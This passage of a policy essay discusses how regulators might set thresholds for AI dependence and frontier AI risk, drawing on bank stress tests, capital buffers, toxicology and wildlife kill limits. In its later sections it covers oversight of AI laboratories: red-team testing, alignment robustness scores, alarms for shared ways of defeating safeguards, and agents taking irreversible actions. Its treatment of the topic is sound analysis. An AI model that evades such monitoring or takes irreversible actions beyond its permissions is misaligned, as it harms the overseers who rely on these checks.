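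The time needed to respond matters as much as the growth rate, and governments have more control over it. If growth were 15 points a year but the hospital could rebuild its capacity in one year instead of three, the trigger would return to 50%. A reserve of retired radiologists, or a training programme kept running at a small scale, might achieve that and could be cheaper than trying to slow the spread of AI.

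The method is much less helpful for a gradual loss of influence. A government could start from an outcome in which a minister orders a change to how benefit claims are decided and nobody can carry it out. Working back, analysts might find that no official still understood the rules, no one was training replacements, and the contract let only the supplier change the system. Each of these conditions is worth monitoring, but the government would have no measure like the count of urgent scans from which to set a limit. The limit would have to be a political judgement about how much control a government should be able to recover, and how quickly.

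### How stress tests did before 2007

Before the financial crisis, authorities in many countries ran stress tests on their whole banking systems. In *Stress-testing macro stress testing* (2012), Borio, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis, who had tested the credit gap, concluded that these tests had failed to reveal the growing weaknesses and had given authorities a false sense of security. They considered such tests, with the methods of the time, unsuited to early warning in calm periods but useful for managing a crisis once it had begun.

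Part of the reason is that a financial system tends to look strongest just before it fails. Late in a boom, few borrowers default and property prices are high, so a model that uses recent data will predict small losses even in a bad scenario. The models also left out most of the ways one bank's troubles spread to others. Iceland was an extreme case. In August 2008 the International Monetary Fund reported that stress tests suggested the country's banking system was resilient, but its three largest banks collapsed that October.

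A scenario about AI could fail in the same way. After several years without a serious outage, its writers might assume that the second supplier would step in or that former radiologists would return to work, because nothing had tested those assumptions. Borio and his colleagues could recommend indicators such as the credit gap alongside stress tests, but AI regulators have no tested indicator to check their scenarios against.

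### Who decides how bad the scenario is

The results also depend on who writes the scenario. A regulator who wanted a trigger of 60% instead of 50% could get it by assuming that radiologists would work harder in an emergency, or that an outage would end before postponed scans became urgent. Hospitals and AI suppliers would have reasons to argue for both assumptions. Officials who feared blame for a disaster might assume the opposite and set the trigger so low that hospitals gained little from AI.

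A stress test with a lenient scenario can pass firms that are close to failing. The regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two huge American mortgage companies, tied their capital requirements to a stress test, which they passed until shortly before the government took them over in September 2008. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) found two main faults in the test. Its scenario assumed too mild a fall in house prices, and the regulator never updated its model while the rule was in force.

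The Fed's current dispute is about similar dangers. Michael Barr, the governor who voted against this year's changes, argued when the board proposed them that publishing the models and scenarios would help banks game the test, turn it into an "ossified exercise" and provide "illusory comfort" (Barr, 2025). Bank lobby groups that support the changes said in a joint statement, quoted in 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, that public comment makes the test more accurate and lets banks plan their capital better. The Fed expects the changes, including the averaging that starts in 2028, to halve the yearly swings in requirements without materially changing their overall level.

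Publishing the scenario probably carries less risk when testing hospitals than when testing banks. A bank that knows the scenario can rearrange its loans to lose less in it while remaining exposed to others. A hospital that knows it will have to read scans without AI for two weeks can prepare mainly by keeping people who can read scans, which is what the regulator wants. It could still cheat by bringing in temporary staff for the day of the test, so the date should be a surprise even if the scenario is public.

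Defenders of scenarios also make the broader argument that a scenario only needs to expose a weakness, not predict anything. The Fed says its scenarios are not forecasts. If a simulated cloud failure reveals that four banks rely on the same supplier for their backup systems, the banks can fix this whether or not the cloud ever fails. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official whom 鲍 also quotes, would go further and stop using stress tests to set capital requirements, but keep them as a flexible way to find vulnerabilities and challenge banks' assumptions.

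This is a good defence of running scenarios but a weaker one of taking a trigger level from them. Four banks sharing a backup supplier are a problem under almost any scenario, whereas a trigger of 50% is right only if the assumed limit, growth rate and response time are all roughly right.

The limit is the easiest of the three to defend, because it can follow from a standard instead of a prediction. A government can require hospitals to read every urgent scan during a two-week loss of AI, much as building codes require houses to withstand a certain wind speed. People can see that choice and argue about whether two weeks is too strict or too lax. The other two numbers are estimates that regulators can correct as they learn more. If a retraining programme showed that hospitals needed four years to rebuild their capacity instead of three, the trigger in the example would fall from 50% to 45%.

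## The view that thresholds should start from a precautionary default

A precautionary default is a protective setting that applies before anyone has shown harm and that officials relax only on evidence. A regulator who distrusts the estimates behind a trigger such as 50% of hospital scans can instead start with a level of unreviewed AI use that is very probably safe. Hospitals or suppliers then have to show that a higher level would be safe too.

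Supporters of a precautionary default argue that when harm is hard to reverse and nobody knows how likely it is, regulators should prefer the mistake that is easier to correct. A default that is too strict denies hospitals some of the benefits of AI until officials relax it, while one that is too lax may lead hospitals to stop training radiologists. That would be hard to reverse, because a doctor in Britain needs five years of specialist training to become a radiologist, and after a long gap there might be few people left to teach new ones.

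A precautionary default also gives companies a reason to produce evidence. Without a rule, a supplier gains little from studying what happens to a hospital when the supplier's system fails. Under a strict default, the supplier needs such a study to sell more. This partly answers the complaint by Casper and colleagues that evidence on AI arrives slowly, although suppliers would still prefer to publish the studies that suit them.

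### Why banks now hold a buffer in normal times

Bank regulators have moved towards a default of this kind even though they have dozens of crises to learn from. The original guide keeps the countercyclical buffer at zero until the credit-to-GDP gap reaches 2 percentage points. A positive neutral rate instead requires banks to hold some of the buffer whenever officials judge risk to be neither low nor high.

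The Basel Committee's *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024) lists 17 jurisdictions that had adopted a positive neutral rate or were about to. Their authorities wanted more capital that they could release in a crisis, including one unrelated to credit, such as a pandemic. They also doubted that they would always recognise rising risk in time. The Committee does not require the approach and takes no position on whether it is better than the alternatives.

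| Jurisdiction | Neutral rate (% of risk-weighted assets) | Main basis for the number |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 2 | Past losses, and judgement or a target for releasable capital |
| United Kingdom | 2 | Stress tests and past losses |
| Sweden | 2 | Judgement or a target for releasable capital |
| Ireland | 1.5 | Stress tests, economic models |
| Czech Republic | 1 | Past losses and risk indicators, among others |
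| Greece | 0.5 | Judgement or a target for releasable capital |

Of the 17, eleven chose 1% and four chose 2%, although their methods differed. The prevalence of round numbers suggests that they relied heavily on judgement. The Dutch central bank, for example, started by making the buffer proportional to Dutch banks' worst accumulated losses between 2007 and 2016, which were €12 billion. But it also wanted a rate large enough to release in stages and small enough not to burden banks too much.

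The European Central Bank (ECB) is developing two more formal methods. One uses a statistical model to explain the returns of 318 banks from 2005 to 2019, then looks at the losses the model cannot explain. A neutral rate of 1% would cover these losses in all but the worst quarter of cases, and 1.5% would cover them in all but the worst tenth. This is an appealing way to set a default because it bases the size of the buffer on the model's past errors, but someone still has to decide what share of cases the buffer should cover.

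The other method simulates a recession at median risk and at high risk. It assumes that the high-risk recession calls for the usual maximum buffer of 2.5%, which gives about 1.3% for median risk. This result depends heavily on the assumed maximum. The Bank of England has estimated that British banks would have needed a buffer of 3.5 to 5% in 2007 to absorb their losses without severely restricting lending. Scaling the ECB's result to that range would give a neutral rate of 1.8 to 2.6%.

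### What happened when regulators released buffers in 2020

Covid-19 was the kind of shock that the credit gap could not have predicted. In March 2020 Sweden cut its buffer from 2.5% to zero, and the Bank of England cut the British one from 1% to zero. The Bank estimated that this would support up to £190 billion of lending to businesses, and it said that it expected to keep the rate at zero for at least a year. The Czech National Bank moved in steps, to 1% in March and 0.5% in June, because it expected banks' surplus capital to absorb the losses. (The Basel Committee gives the Czech starting rate as 1.25% in one passage and 2% in another.)

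Sweden's regulator thought the release had helped lending, and introduced a neutral rate a year later. Couaillier, Reghezza and colleagues (2022) found in *How to release capital requirements during a pandemic?* that capital relief helped euro area banks lend to firms, but only when it was permanent or came through an established process with a long release period.

The pandemic provides limited evidence for the neutral rate itself. Most countries introduced a neutral rate only afterwards, so few had a buffer built this way to release when the pandemic began. Government support also spared banks the losses that the buffer is meant to absorb.

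Regulators have still kept building buffers. The ECB reported in May that every country in the banking union, the group whose largest banks it supervises, had some form of releasable buffer by early 2026. It stressed that authorities can release a buffer only if they have already built it. It also wants to merge the EU's five macroprudential buffers into two, one releasable and one not. RTTNews' *Czech Central Bank Raises Countercyclical Capital Buffer Rate* reports that the Czech National Bank raised the buffer by a quarter of a percentage point because of strong lending, rising debt and higher house prices.

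The ECB speech *Effective macroprudential policy in an uncertain world* (2026) is dated 2 December. On the same day, ECB vice-president Boris Vujčić told a conference in Frankfurt that rising risks and more complex challenges were testing the financial system, according to EconoTimes' *ECB’s Vujčić Warns as AI Valuations and Fiscal Imbalances Cloud Outlook* (2026). In its November review, the ECB recommended keeping the existing buffers because it judged that they were not holding back lending. Lithuania will raise its countercyclical buffer from 1% to 1.25% in August 2027, and Croatia will raise its own from 2% to 2.25% that October.

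The neutral buffer is a reserve that banks can use in a crisis, and it leaves them free to lend. The equivalent for AI dependence would be for hospitals to maintain a reserve of people who can still do the work without AI, even when nothing seemed wrong. However, AI regulators would have to find another basis for sizing the reserve, because they lack the recorded losses that bank regulators could use.

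### Safety factors in toxicology

Toxicologists set limits for food additives without waiting for anyone to fall ill. They feed the additive to animals at several doses, find the highest dose that causes no observed harm, and usually divide it by 100. Rats fed 4,000 milligrams of the sweetener aspartame per kilogram of body weight a day showed no harm, so an international expert committee set the acceptable daily intake for people at 40 milligrams per kilogram.

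Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration proposed the factor of 100 in 1954. Toxicologists now usually explain it as a factor of 10 for differences between animals and people, multiplied by another 10 for differences among people. In 1993 Andrew Renwick proposed splitting the first 10 into 4 for how the body absorbs and removes a chemical and 2.5 for how strongly the body reacts to it. If a study shows that people and rats remove a chemical at the same rate, the 4 becomes 1 and the total factor falls from 100 to 25. Companies therefore know which evidence would relax the limit, and by how much.

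An AI regulator could copy this structure but not the number. Suppose a hospital can cope for three days without reading scans. Hospitals in a pilot might differ threefold in how long they take to resume reading them, and a national outage might double that time because hospitals could not borrow staff from one another. The combined factor is six, so the limit for a typical pilot hospital to resume would be half a day. If later drills showed that hospitals differed only twofold, the factor would fall to four and the limit would rise to 18 hours.

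Toxicology also shows how such a rule can go wrong. If ten animals all stay healthy, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 26%, by the formula used earlier for quiet years. A small study is more likely to miss harm, so it can produce a laxer limit than a large one. A rule that started from the highest dependence without observed harm would similarly reward the hospitals that looked least carefully for harm. Many toxicologists now prefer to fit a curve to the results at all doses and base the limit on the cautious end of its uncertainty range, so better studies tend to produce higher limits.

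### How many whales a fishery may kill

American law limits how many marine mammals people may kill by accident, mostly in fishing gear. The US Marine Mammal Protection Act has used this formula since 1994:

limit = minimum population × ½ × maximum growth rate × recovery factor

For a population of at least 1,000 whales, with the standard growth rate of 4% a year and a recovery factor of 0.5, the limit is 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 10 deaths a year, where 0.02 is half the growth rate.

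The half comes from a simple model in which a population grows more slowly as it fills its habitat. At half the habitat's capacity, it grows at half its maximum rate, so removing that share each year would hold it there. A recovery factor of 0.5 halves the share removed, so the population would settle at three quarters of capacity.

The biologist Paul Wade tuned the rule in *Calculating limits to the allowable human-caused mortality of cetaceans and pinnipeds* (1998) by simulating populations that lost exactly the permitted number of animals every year. He required at least 95% of the populations that began at their most productive size to be at or above that size after 20 years. He also required at least 95% of those that began at 30% of carrying capacity to recover to their most productive size within 100 years.

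The populations passed when Wade defined the minimum population as roughly the 20th percentile of the survey estimate, which the true number has about an 80% chance of exceeding. A recovery factor of 0.5 was enough for them to pass even when Wade assumed plausible errors in the data, such as people killing more animals than they reported. Wade could therefore choose the percentile and the recovery factor without observing any extinctions.

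Better data automatically raise the limit, so a fishery that wants a higher limit has a reason to support better surveys. Suppose a survey estimates a population at 1,180. If the standard error is 20% of the estimate, the minimum is about 1,000 and the limit is 10 deaths. If the standard error is 80%, the minimum is about 650 and the limit is 6.5 deaths.

A health ministry could adapt the formula to limit how many radiologists' posts hospitals may cut each year because of AI. In a hypothetical example, at least 1,000 radiologists pass a test of reading scans without AI, and training can increase their number by at most 6% a year. Using half that growth rate and a recovery factor of 0.5, hospitals could cut 1,000 × 0.03 × 0.5 = 15 posts a year. The comparison is reasonable because radiologists train their own successors, so a smaller profession also recovers more slowly.

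The ministry could then simulate errors, such as a test that overstates the skill of doctors who are out of practice. Biologists have measured how fast some whale and seal populations grow when people stop killing them, but nobody has measured how fast a profession regains a skill it has mostly lost. The simulation would therefore show whether the rule was robust to the ministry's assumptions without showing that they were right.

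A well-designed limit also needs political support. The limit for the North Atlantic right whale is below one death a year, and deaths have exceeded it for years. Yet in December 2022 Congress declared the existing rules for the American lobster fishery sufficient through 2028. Six months later a federal appeals court ruled under a different law, the Endangered Species Act, that officials could not rely on worst-case assumptions when they were required to determine what was likely. Officials who wanted a precautionary default for AI might therefore need a law that explicitly allowed one. For a similar reason, Hong Kong changed its banking rules in 2023 so that regulators could set a buffer even without excessive credit growth.

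### The defaults that AI policy has so far

The EU's AI Act contains a default that companies can rebut. If training a general-purpose model took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities". Its developer must then test it, reduce any systemic risks and report serious incidents. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. The Commission did not have to show that any model above the threshold had caused harm.

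The Commission can also change the threshold itself, whereas changing California's equivalent requires a vote of the legislature. It may need to, since the research group Epoch AI had already identified over 30 models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by June 2025.

Training compute is a poor measure of dependence, but the Act also has a presumption based on the number of business users, which is a better one. When the Commission decides whether to apply the same duties to a model below the compute threshold, one criterion is the model's impact on the EU market. The Act presumes a high impact if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. A rule on structural risk could start from a similar count, although ten hospitals that cannot read scans without a model depend on it more than 10,000 firms that use it to edit emails.

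*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, by Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, makes the general case for erring on the side of safety. It argues that data on severe AI risks are too scarce for anything better than "good, not perfect" thresholds, and recommends leaving a margin below the level that seems dangerous. For instance, if a company's red line is a model that matches human experts in knowledge of dangerous weapons, the paper suggests acting about halfway to that level, especially if the company plans to release the model's weights.

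Proponents also suggest comparing a threshold with the upper end of an estimate's uncertainty range. Suppose the threshold is a 10% increase in attackers' chance of success, and a study estimates a 7% increase, with a range of 3% to 12%. The central estimate is below the threshold, but the upper end is above it, so the developer would need a larger study before treating the model as safe.

These recommendations are mainly for developers of single models. A first draft covered only dangerous capabilities, but the final version added slower harms to society, such as job losses and discrimination from AI systems in critical fields. The advice on uncertainty would apply equally well to a hospital's measured dependence. Raman and colleagues also warn that if developers compare each new model only with existing ones, every step looks small while the total risk keeps growing. Similarly, a hospital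 whose unreviewed share rises by 5 percentage points a year would look safe compared with the previous year, but after ten years the share would be 50 points higher. A default for dependence should therefore use a fixed baseline.

The suggested margin has a weaker basis than the whale rule. Wade showed that a recovery factor of 0.5 kept simulated populations safe under particular errors, but Raman and colleagues offer no comparable test of whether halfway is far enough or further than necessary.

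### A model in which only prevention works

Regulators could also allow AI to spread freely, watch it closely and step in when something goes wrong. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) argue mathematically that this approach fails for irreversible events. They work in the US Federal Reserve System but write in a personal capacity. They study AI agents that act on their own in finance, many of which share an underlying model.

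A simplified version of the argument runs as follows. If irreversible disasters occur at a constant rate of λ per year, the chance of at least one within *T* years is

1 − e^(−λ*T*)

If the rate λ is 1% a year, the chance over ten years is about 9.5%. The formula has no term for monitoring, so only prevention that lowers λ can reduce the risk. Halving λ would cut the ten-year chance to 4.9%.

The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that human review cannot intercept the irreversible action. The second, which Nagaraj and Lee call commit-exogeneity, is in effect that the rate of irreversible events does not depend on anything the monitors do. If reviewers could stop half of the dangerous actions before they took effect, the ten-year chance would also fall to 4.9%. The assumptions are plausible for an agent that can send payments in milliseconds, but less so for a bank that holds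 large payments for an hour.

The assumptions behind a precautionary default fit a slow loss of skill poorly. A health ministry could watch the number of trainee radiologists fall for years and still have time to respond. The assumptions would become realistic only once too few teachers remained to train new radiologists, so the argument supports a firm limit before that point more than it supports strict limits from the start.

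Two other results of the model may be more useful for structural risk. First, firms spend too little on prevention because others bear part of the damage from a failure, and the shortfall grows with how far a failure would spread. That is a reason to make a default compulsory. Second, the model separates prevention that removes a dangerous option from detection that has to keep up with better AI. For example, a rule that no AI agent may delete a hospital's backup records would not need a new threshold whenever agents improved. Nagaraj and Lee describe their numbers as illustrative and call calibration the central open problem, so the model supports having a default but does not show what its level should be.

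### Whether precaution forbids everything

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to precaution in *Laws of Fear* (2005). A principle that forbids anything that might cause serious harm also forbids many precautions, because they might cause serious harm too. It therefore rules out acting, doing nothing and everything in between. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they focus on the most vivid danger.

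Germany closed nuclear plants as a precaution after the Fukushima accident. Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. They put the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution.

A limit on medical AI could also lead to deaths. In Sweden's MASAI trial, which involved about 106,000 women, breast screening with AI support found 29% more cancers than standard screening and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%. A default that kept AI out of screening would have prevented those benefits. A default that required one human reader would have preserved them, because at least one radiologist still read every scan in the trial, and the AI's output helped determine whether a second read it too. Even that default would not have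 fully prevented dependence on AI, because a hospital with 44% less reading to do may eventually employ fewer radiologists.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner replies to objections like Sunstein's by narrowing the principle. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), he uses conditions from John Rawls to specify when it is reasonable to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Decision-makers must lack reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and face alternatives with unacceptable outcomes. The threats must also be realistic, so the principle does not require precautions against every imaginable harm.

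The condition about gains is the hardest for medical AI to meet, since patients care a great deal about finding more cancers. Gardiner's argument therefore supports a reserve of trained staff better than it supports a tight cap on AI use, because the reserve costs money but sacrifices little of AI's benefit.

Daniel Steel, another philosopher, answers the charge of paralysis more directly in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). Steel requires consistency: the version of the principle that justifies a precaution must not also rule it out. Suppose a ministry bans unreviewed scans because they could plausibly lead to a disaster. If radiologists are scarce, the ban could just as plausibly cause deaths by lengthening waiting lists, so the same standard rules out the ban. The ministry would have to demand stronger evidence of harm or find a different precaution, such as regular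 drills. Among the precautions that pass this test, Steel prefers the least costly.

These replies show that precaution can guide decisions, but only if people also examine the harm the precaution might do. Sunstein accepts a narrower principle for irreversible harm, under which it can be worth giving something up to keep options open. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much to give up, which depends on how the harm from acting too early compares with the harm from acting too late.

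### What evidence should relax a default on AI dependence

A precautionary default that nobody knows how to relax is in practice a permanent limit, so a regulator should say in advance what evidence would be enough to relax it. For a hospital, passing a drill is better evidence than going a year without a crisis, because the hospital could have failed the drill.

A regulator that combines a default with drills can gather evidence much faster than one that waits for accidents. Suppose it will allow more unreviewed scans once it is 95% confident that the chance of staff failing to resume the work in time is below 1 in 10. That takes 29 drills if all of them succeed, or 46 if one fails. A single hospital running one drill a year would need decades, but 50 hospitals could provide the evidence within a year.

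The drills would have to resemble the feared crisis. A hospital that practises alone can send urgent scans to its neighbours, which would be impossible if they had all lost the same system. Some drills should therefore involve a whole region at once, although the regulator would then have fewer independent results.

Early success could still mislead, because most of today's radiologists learned to read scans before AI was common, and a drill tests skills that the next generation may not have. The regulator should look separately at doctors who trained with AI, though it may take several years before there are enough of them. A strict default also limits what anyone can learn, since nobody will find out whether 40% is safe if no hospital may exceed 20%. The regulator could let a few hospitals go higher, provided that others nearby have enough staff to cover for them.

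The Netherlands recently relaxed a banking safeguard in a way that AI regulators could follow. The ECB reports that in April the country decided to let a rule on mortgage risk expire because housing market risks had gradually declined and it expected banks to cope without the rule. An AI regulator could likewise ask for evidence both that failures had become less likely and that people could cope with one if it happened.

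It could also relax the default in steps, for instance from 20% to 30%, with each step expiring unless new drills supported it. A major change of AI system would be a reason to repeat the drills early. Each step should still last long enough for hospitals to plan around it, since banks in 2020 made little use of relief they thought might soon end.

The closest equivalent to a drill for a gradual loss of influence is an attempt to reverse a decision. In the earlier example of benefit claims, a government could order a change to the system and record whether its own staff could carry it out without the supplier's help. Repeated success would be evidence that people still had control, but only over the kinds of change the government had tried. Officials might choose easy changes to make themselves look capable, so an auditor or a parliamentary committee should make the choice.

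## The view that officials should follow a public indicator but keep discretion

Drills and scenarios can improve a first guess at a trigger level, but the guess will probably still be wrong. Guided discretion allows for this error. Officials must respond publicly to a standard indicator but may depart from it if they give reasons. Bank regulators already set the countercyclical capital buffer this way, and the Bank for International Settlements lists the decisions of every Basel Committee member on a public dashboard, *Countercyclical capital buffer (CCyB)*.

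The attraction of this view is that an indicator can be useful even if it is inaccurate, because officials have to explain their decisions when it passes a set level. Suppose a health ministry publishes the share of hospital scans that AI reads without human review, with a reference level of 50%. When the share reaches 55%, the minister must either act or say why not. The minister might answer that in recent drills, hospital staff resumed reading the scans within a day. Others can check that claim the following year, and if it proves wrong, the ministry knows which assumption to correct. Even without a crisis, after a few years the ministry has a record of readings, decisions and reasons, which it would not have if the minister relied on private judgement.

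Discretion also protects against an indicator's known faults, such as the credit gap's failure to show when officials should let banks use the buffer.

### Mehta's measures for AI laboratories

Mehta proposed the most detailed version for AI in July 2026. It covers only systems that AI laboratories use internally, which are often their most capable and among the least regulated. Half of the proposal sends reports of dangerous abilities and security breaches through a government coordinator to teams with prepared responses, and the other half uses measurements to set safeguards.

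The main measurement is Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR), an estimate of how much damage a misaligned model could do:

ECAR = *C* × *A* × *R*

*C* is the model's effective training compute. *A* is its autonomy, from 0 for a model that cannot act on its own to 1 for the most autonomous system in the sector. *R* is its reach, the share of other systems and users it could affect, scaled so that the most widely deployed model scores 1. Because the three factors are multiplied, a powerful model in a sealed environment scores close to zero. A laboratory could quickly connect such a model to other systems, so Mehta would set a small minimum reach for very capable models.

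Two more measures determine how strict the safeguards should be. Cumulative Red-Team Hours counts the hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, giving less weight to hours from testers who depend on the laboratory or have limited access. The Alignment Robustness Score, from 0 to 1, measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

Mehta applies all three to an imaginary research agent called Model X. Its training compute is 3 × 10²⁶ operations, its autonomy is 0.70 and its reach is 0.15, which gives an ECAR of 3.15 × 10²⁵. But the laboratory has disclosed only some of the tools the agent can use, so the agent's autonomy could be as high as 0.85 and its reach as high as 0.25. Mehta's rule uses these upper estimates.

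| Measure | Model X | Level for the strictest tier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECAR, upper estimate | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ or more | In the strictest tier |
| Cumulative Red-Team Hours | 588 | At least 1,000 | Too little testing |
| Alignment Robustness Score | 0.62 | At least 0.75 | Not robust enough |

The laboratory must then restrict the agent's network access, stop it from writing to production software until an independent audit, freeze its users and tools, and submit to independent tests.

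The testers logged 1,680 hours, but 1,200 of these came from the laboratory's own staff and count for only 0.3 each. A national AI safety institute contributed 80 hours, which count for 32 because it could not look inside the model. Those hours would have counted for 80 with full access, so the laboratory has a reason to give outside testers that access.

The reward for openness is weaker than Mehta suggests, however. Mehta says that partial disclosure puts Model X in the strictest tier. But if the laboratory disclosed every tool and this fixed autonomy at 0.70, the upper estimate would still be above the line, at 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.25 = 5.25 × 10²⁵. To get below the line, the laboratory would also have to narrow the range for reach.

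Mehta calls the access weights placeholders and all the thresholds in the example illustrative. Pilot exercises would have to supply the real values.

### An index of how fast AI is advancing

The Capability Surge Index takes the role of the credit-to-GDP gap. It tracks how fast total ECAR is growing across the most important laboratories. It also includes two faster-moving inputs, the trend in benchmark scores for AI agents and whether any model has crossed a danger level declared in advance. Mehta sets no trigger level for the index. When it rises, the coordinator must publicly decide whether to tighten the safeguards, and keeps the final say.

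Mehta combines two kinds of trigger. Trailing measures, averaged over weeks to a few quarters, set the baseline level of safeguards. Laboratories would find it harder to time a release around a moving average than to stay just below a fixed threshold. Preset triggers, such as a model passing a test of dangerous ability, can tighten the safeguards immediately.

The index can mislead officials about structural risk because it scores autonomy and reach relative to the current leader, so it can fall while the sector becomes more dangerous. Suppose five laboratories have models with equal compute and reach. The leader scores 1 for autonomy and the other four score 0.8, for a total of 4.2. If the leader's next model is twice as autonomous, it still scores 1, but the others drop to 0.4 and the total falls to 2.6. The benchmark trend might reveal the change, but a fixed scale would avoid the problem.

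A measure of growth can also miss danger that builds slowly. If hospitals raised their unreviewed share by 2 percentage points a year, an index of growth would stay low even as the share reached 90%. An index of dependence should therefore include the level as well as the growth rate.

With that change, the design could work for dependence on AI. The ministry could use the average unreviewed share over the past year to decide how often hospitals must run recovery drills. If two hospitals with the same AI supplier failed drills in the same quarter, the ministry could immediately require human sign-off. This rule would resemble Mehta's alarm for shared weaknesses, which goes off when the same way of defeating safeguards works at two or more laboratories within a reporting period.

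### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

Mehta lists several places where the analogy fails, including the lack of a central bank rescue and the speed of AI's progress. Capability also does not appear on a balance sheet, so auditors have no accounts to check, and no market continuously prices the risk a laboratory poses. Anthropic has since listed its shares, but a share price mostly reflects expected profits, not the harm a company might do to others.

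Mehta also raises a harsher objection, that the system would look as rigorous as banking regulation but lack the conditions that make banking regulation work. Its measures are estimates built on other estimates, and the American agencies that would run it currently have no mandate to enforce it and little inclination to do so. The system might therefore give false assurance. Mehta responds by treating the measures as instruments that pilot exercises can calibrate or prove wrong.

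The exercises would simulate events such as the theft of an internal agent and measure how quickly people responded. They would test the reporting system well and could expose a measure that two trained evaluators scored differently. They would not show whether danger begins at 5 × 10²⁵ or at ten times that level.

### Whether discretion leads to inaction

Officials with discretion often have reasons not to act. Raising a countercyclical buffer annoys banks at once, while the benefit comes years later in a crisis that may never happen. By the end of 2019, about a dozen jurisdictions had a buffer above zero in force, nearly all of them in Europe. Only four of them, Britain, France, Hong Kong and Sweden, were members of the Basel Committee, which had designed the buffer. Switzerland had a version that applied only to mortgages.

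The United States is the best-known case of inaction. The Federal Reserve adopted its framework for the buffer in 2016 and entered the pandemic with the rate still at zero. One governor, Lael Brainard, voted against keeping it at zero in March 2019. But the American credit gap was well below zero in those years, so the Basel guide also implied a buffer of zero. Britain's gap was negative too, but the Bank of England used its discretion to set a rate of 1%.

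China and Canada are better examples of officials not following the indicator. In 2016 the Bank for International Settlements put the credit gap at about 30 percentage points in China and 12 in Canada, both above the level at which the guide reaches its maximum. Neither country raised the buffer, although Canada introduced a separate one for its largest banks in 2018. Neither had a systemic banking crisis within three years, so both readings would be false alarms under the test that Drehmann and colleagues used, and officials may have been right to wait.

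The record shows that a public indicator alone doesn't make officials act, but it doesn't prove that discretion makes them too passive. Much of the world had no buffer to release when the pandemic came, and the later spread of positive neutral rates suggests that many regulators thought they had waited too long.

One remedy would be to make officials justify withholding a safeguard rather than imposing it. When the indicator crossed its threshold, the safeguard would take effect after, say, 60 days unless officials published a reason to stop it. They would have to name the evidence that would change their minds, and the reason would expire after a year. Officials could still depart from the indicator, but leaving the safeguard off would no longer be the easiest choice.

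### What happened when Anthropic reached its threshold

Discretion can also weaken the consequences of crossing a threshold. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for how much AI speeds up its own research. Like a structural indicator, this threshold is based on a trend across models, though it concerns one company's models rather than society's dependence on them.

The policy originally committed Anthropic to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. A new version in February 2026 replaced the pause commitments with published safety roadmaps and risk reports, as Mehta notes. The company also revised the research threshold itself before its August report, according to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026).

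*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways Anthropic can reach the current threshold. One is to have a model that could replace all its research staff at competitive cost. The other is for the pace of progress to double, so that one year brings as much progress as two years did before. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely. The doubling counts whether Anthropic has observed it or only expects it.

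| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| August | Anthropic reports that AI is speeding up its progress by less than a factor of two |
| 26 October | Its filing to sell shares warns that it might notice a large acceleration only afterwards |
| 2 November | An amended filing admits that this has happened before and says the company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes its assessment |
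| 10 November | A second amendment says that Anthropic has met the threshold |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a waiting period and a delay to its next model |

METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that their main benchmark gave a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The staff guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

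A threshold of two lies well inside that interval, so the measurement could not show whether Anthropic had crossed it, and someone had to decide how to treat the uncertainty. The cautious rule described earlier compares the upper end of the range with the threshold, so under that rule 2.8 would have counted as a crossing.

The decision had been even closer in the summer. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version of the August report called it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators and thought "roughly two" would have told the public more than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner notes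 that most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

In November Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. This was reasonable because benchmark results lag behind the research that produces them. Acting on forecasts gains lead time, as the Basel Committee's lower threshold does. But outsiders could not check these forecasts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material included forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

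The declaration appeared in a document for investors. Zinner, writing two days later, found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. Securities law, which penalises companies for misleading investors, may have done more than the safety policy to make the crossing public.

### What followed from the crossing

Once the threshold is met, Anthropic's policy calls for the company to monitor its internal AI development more closely, do more security research, test its models' alignment systematically and improve its internal testing of safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed part of this work, a goal for testing its biological weapons safeguards, in October, before it declared the threshold met. These plans concern oversight and security rather than the speed of progress. The policy also recommends stricter measures for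 the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

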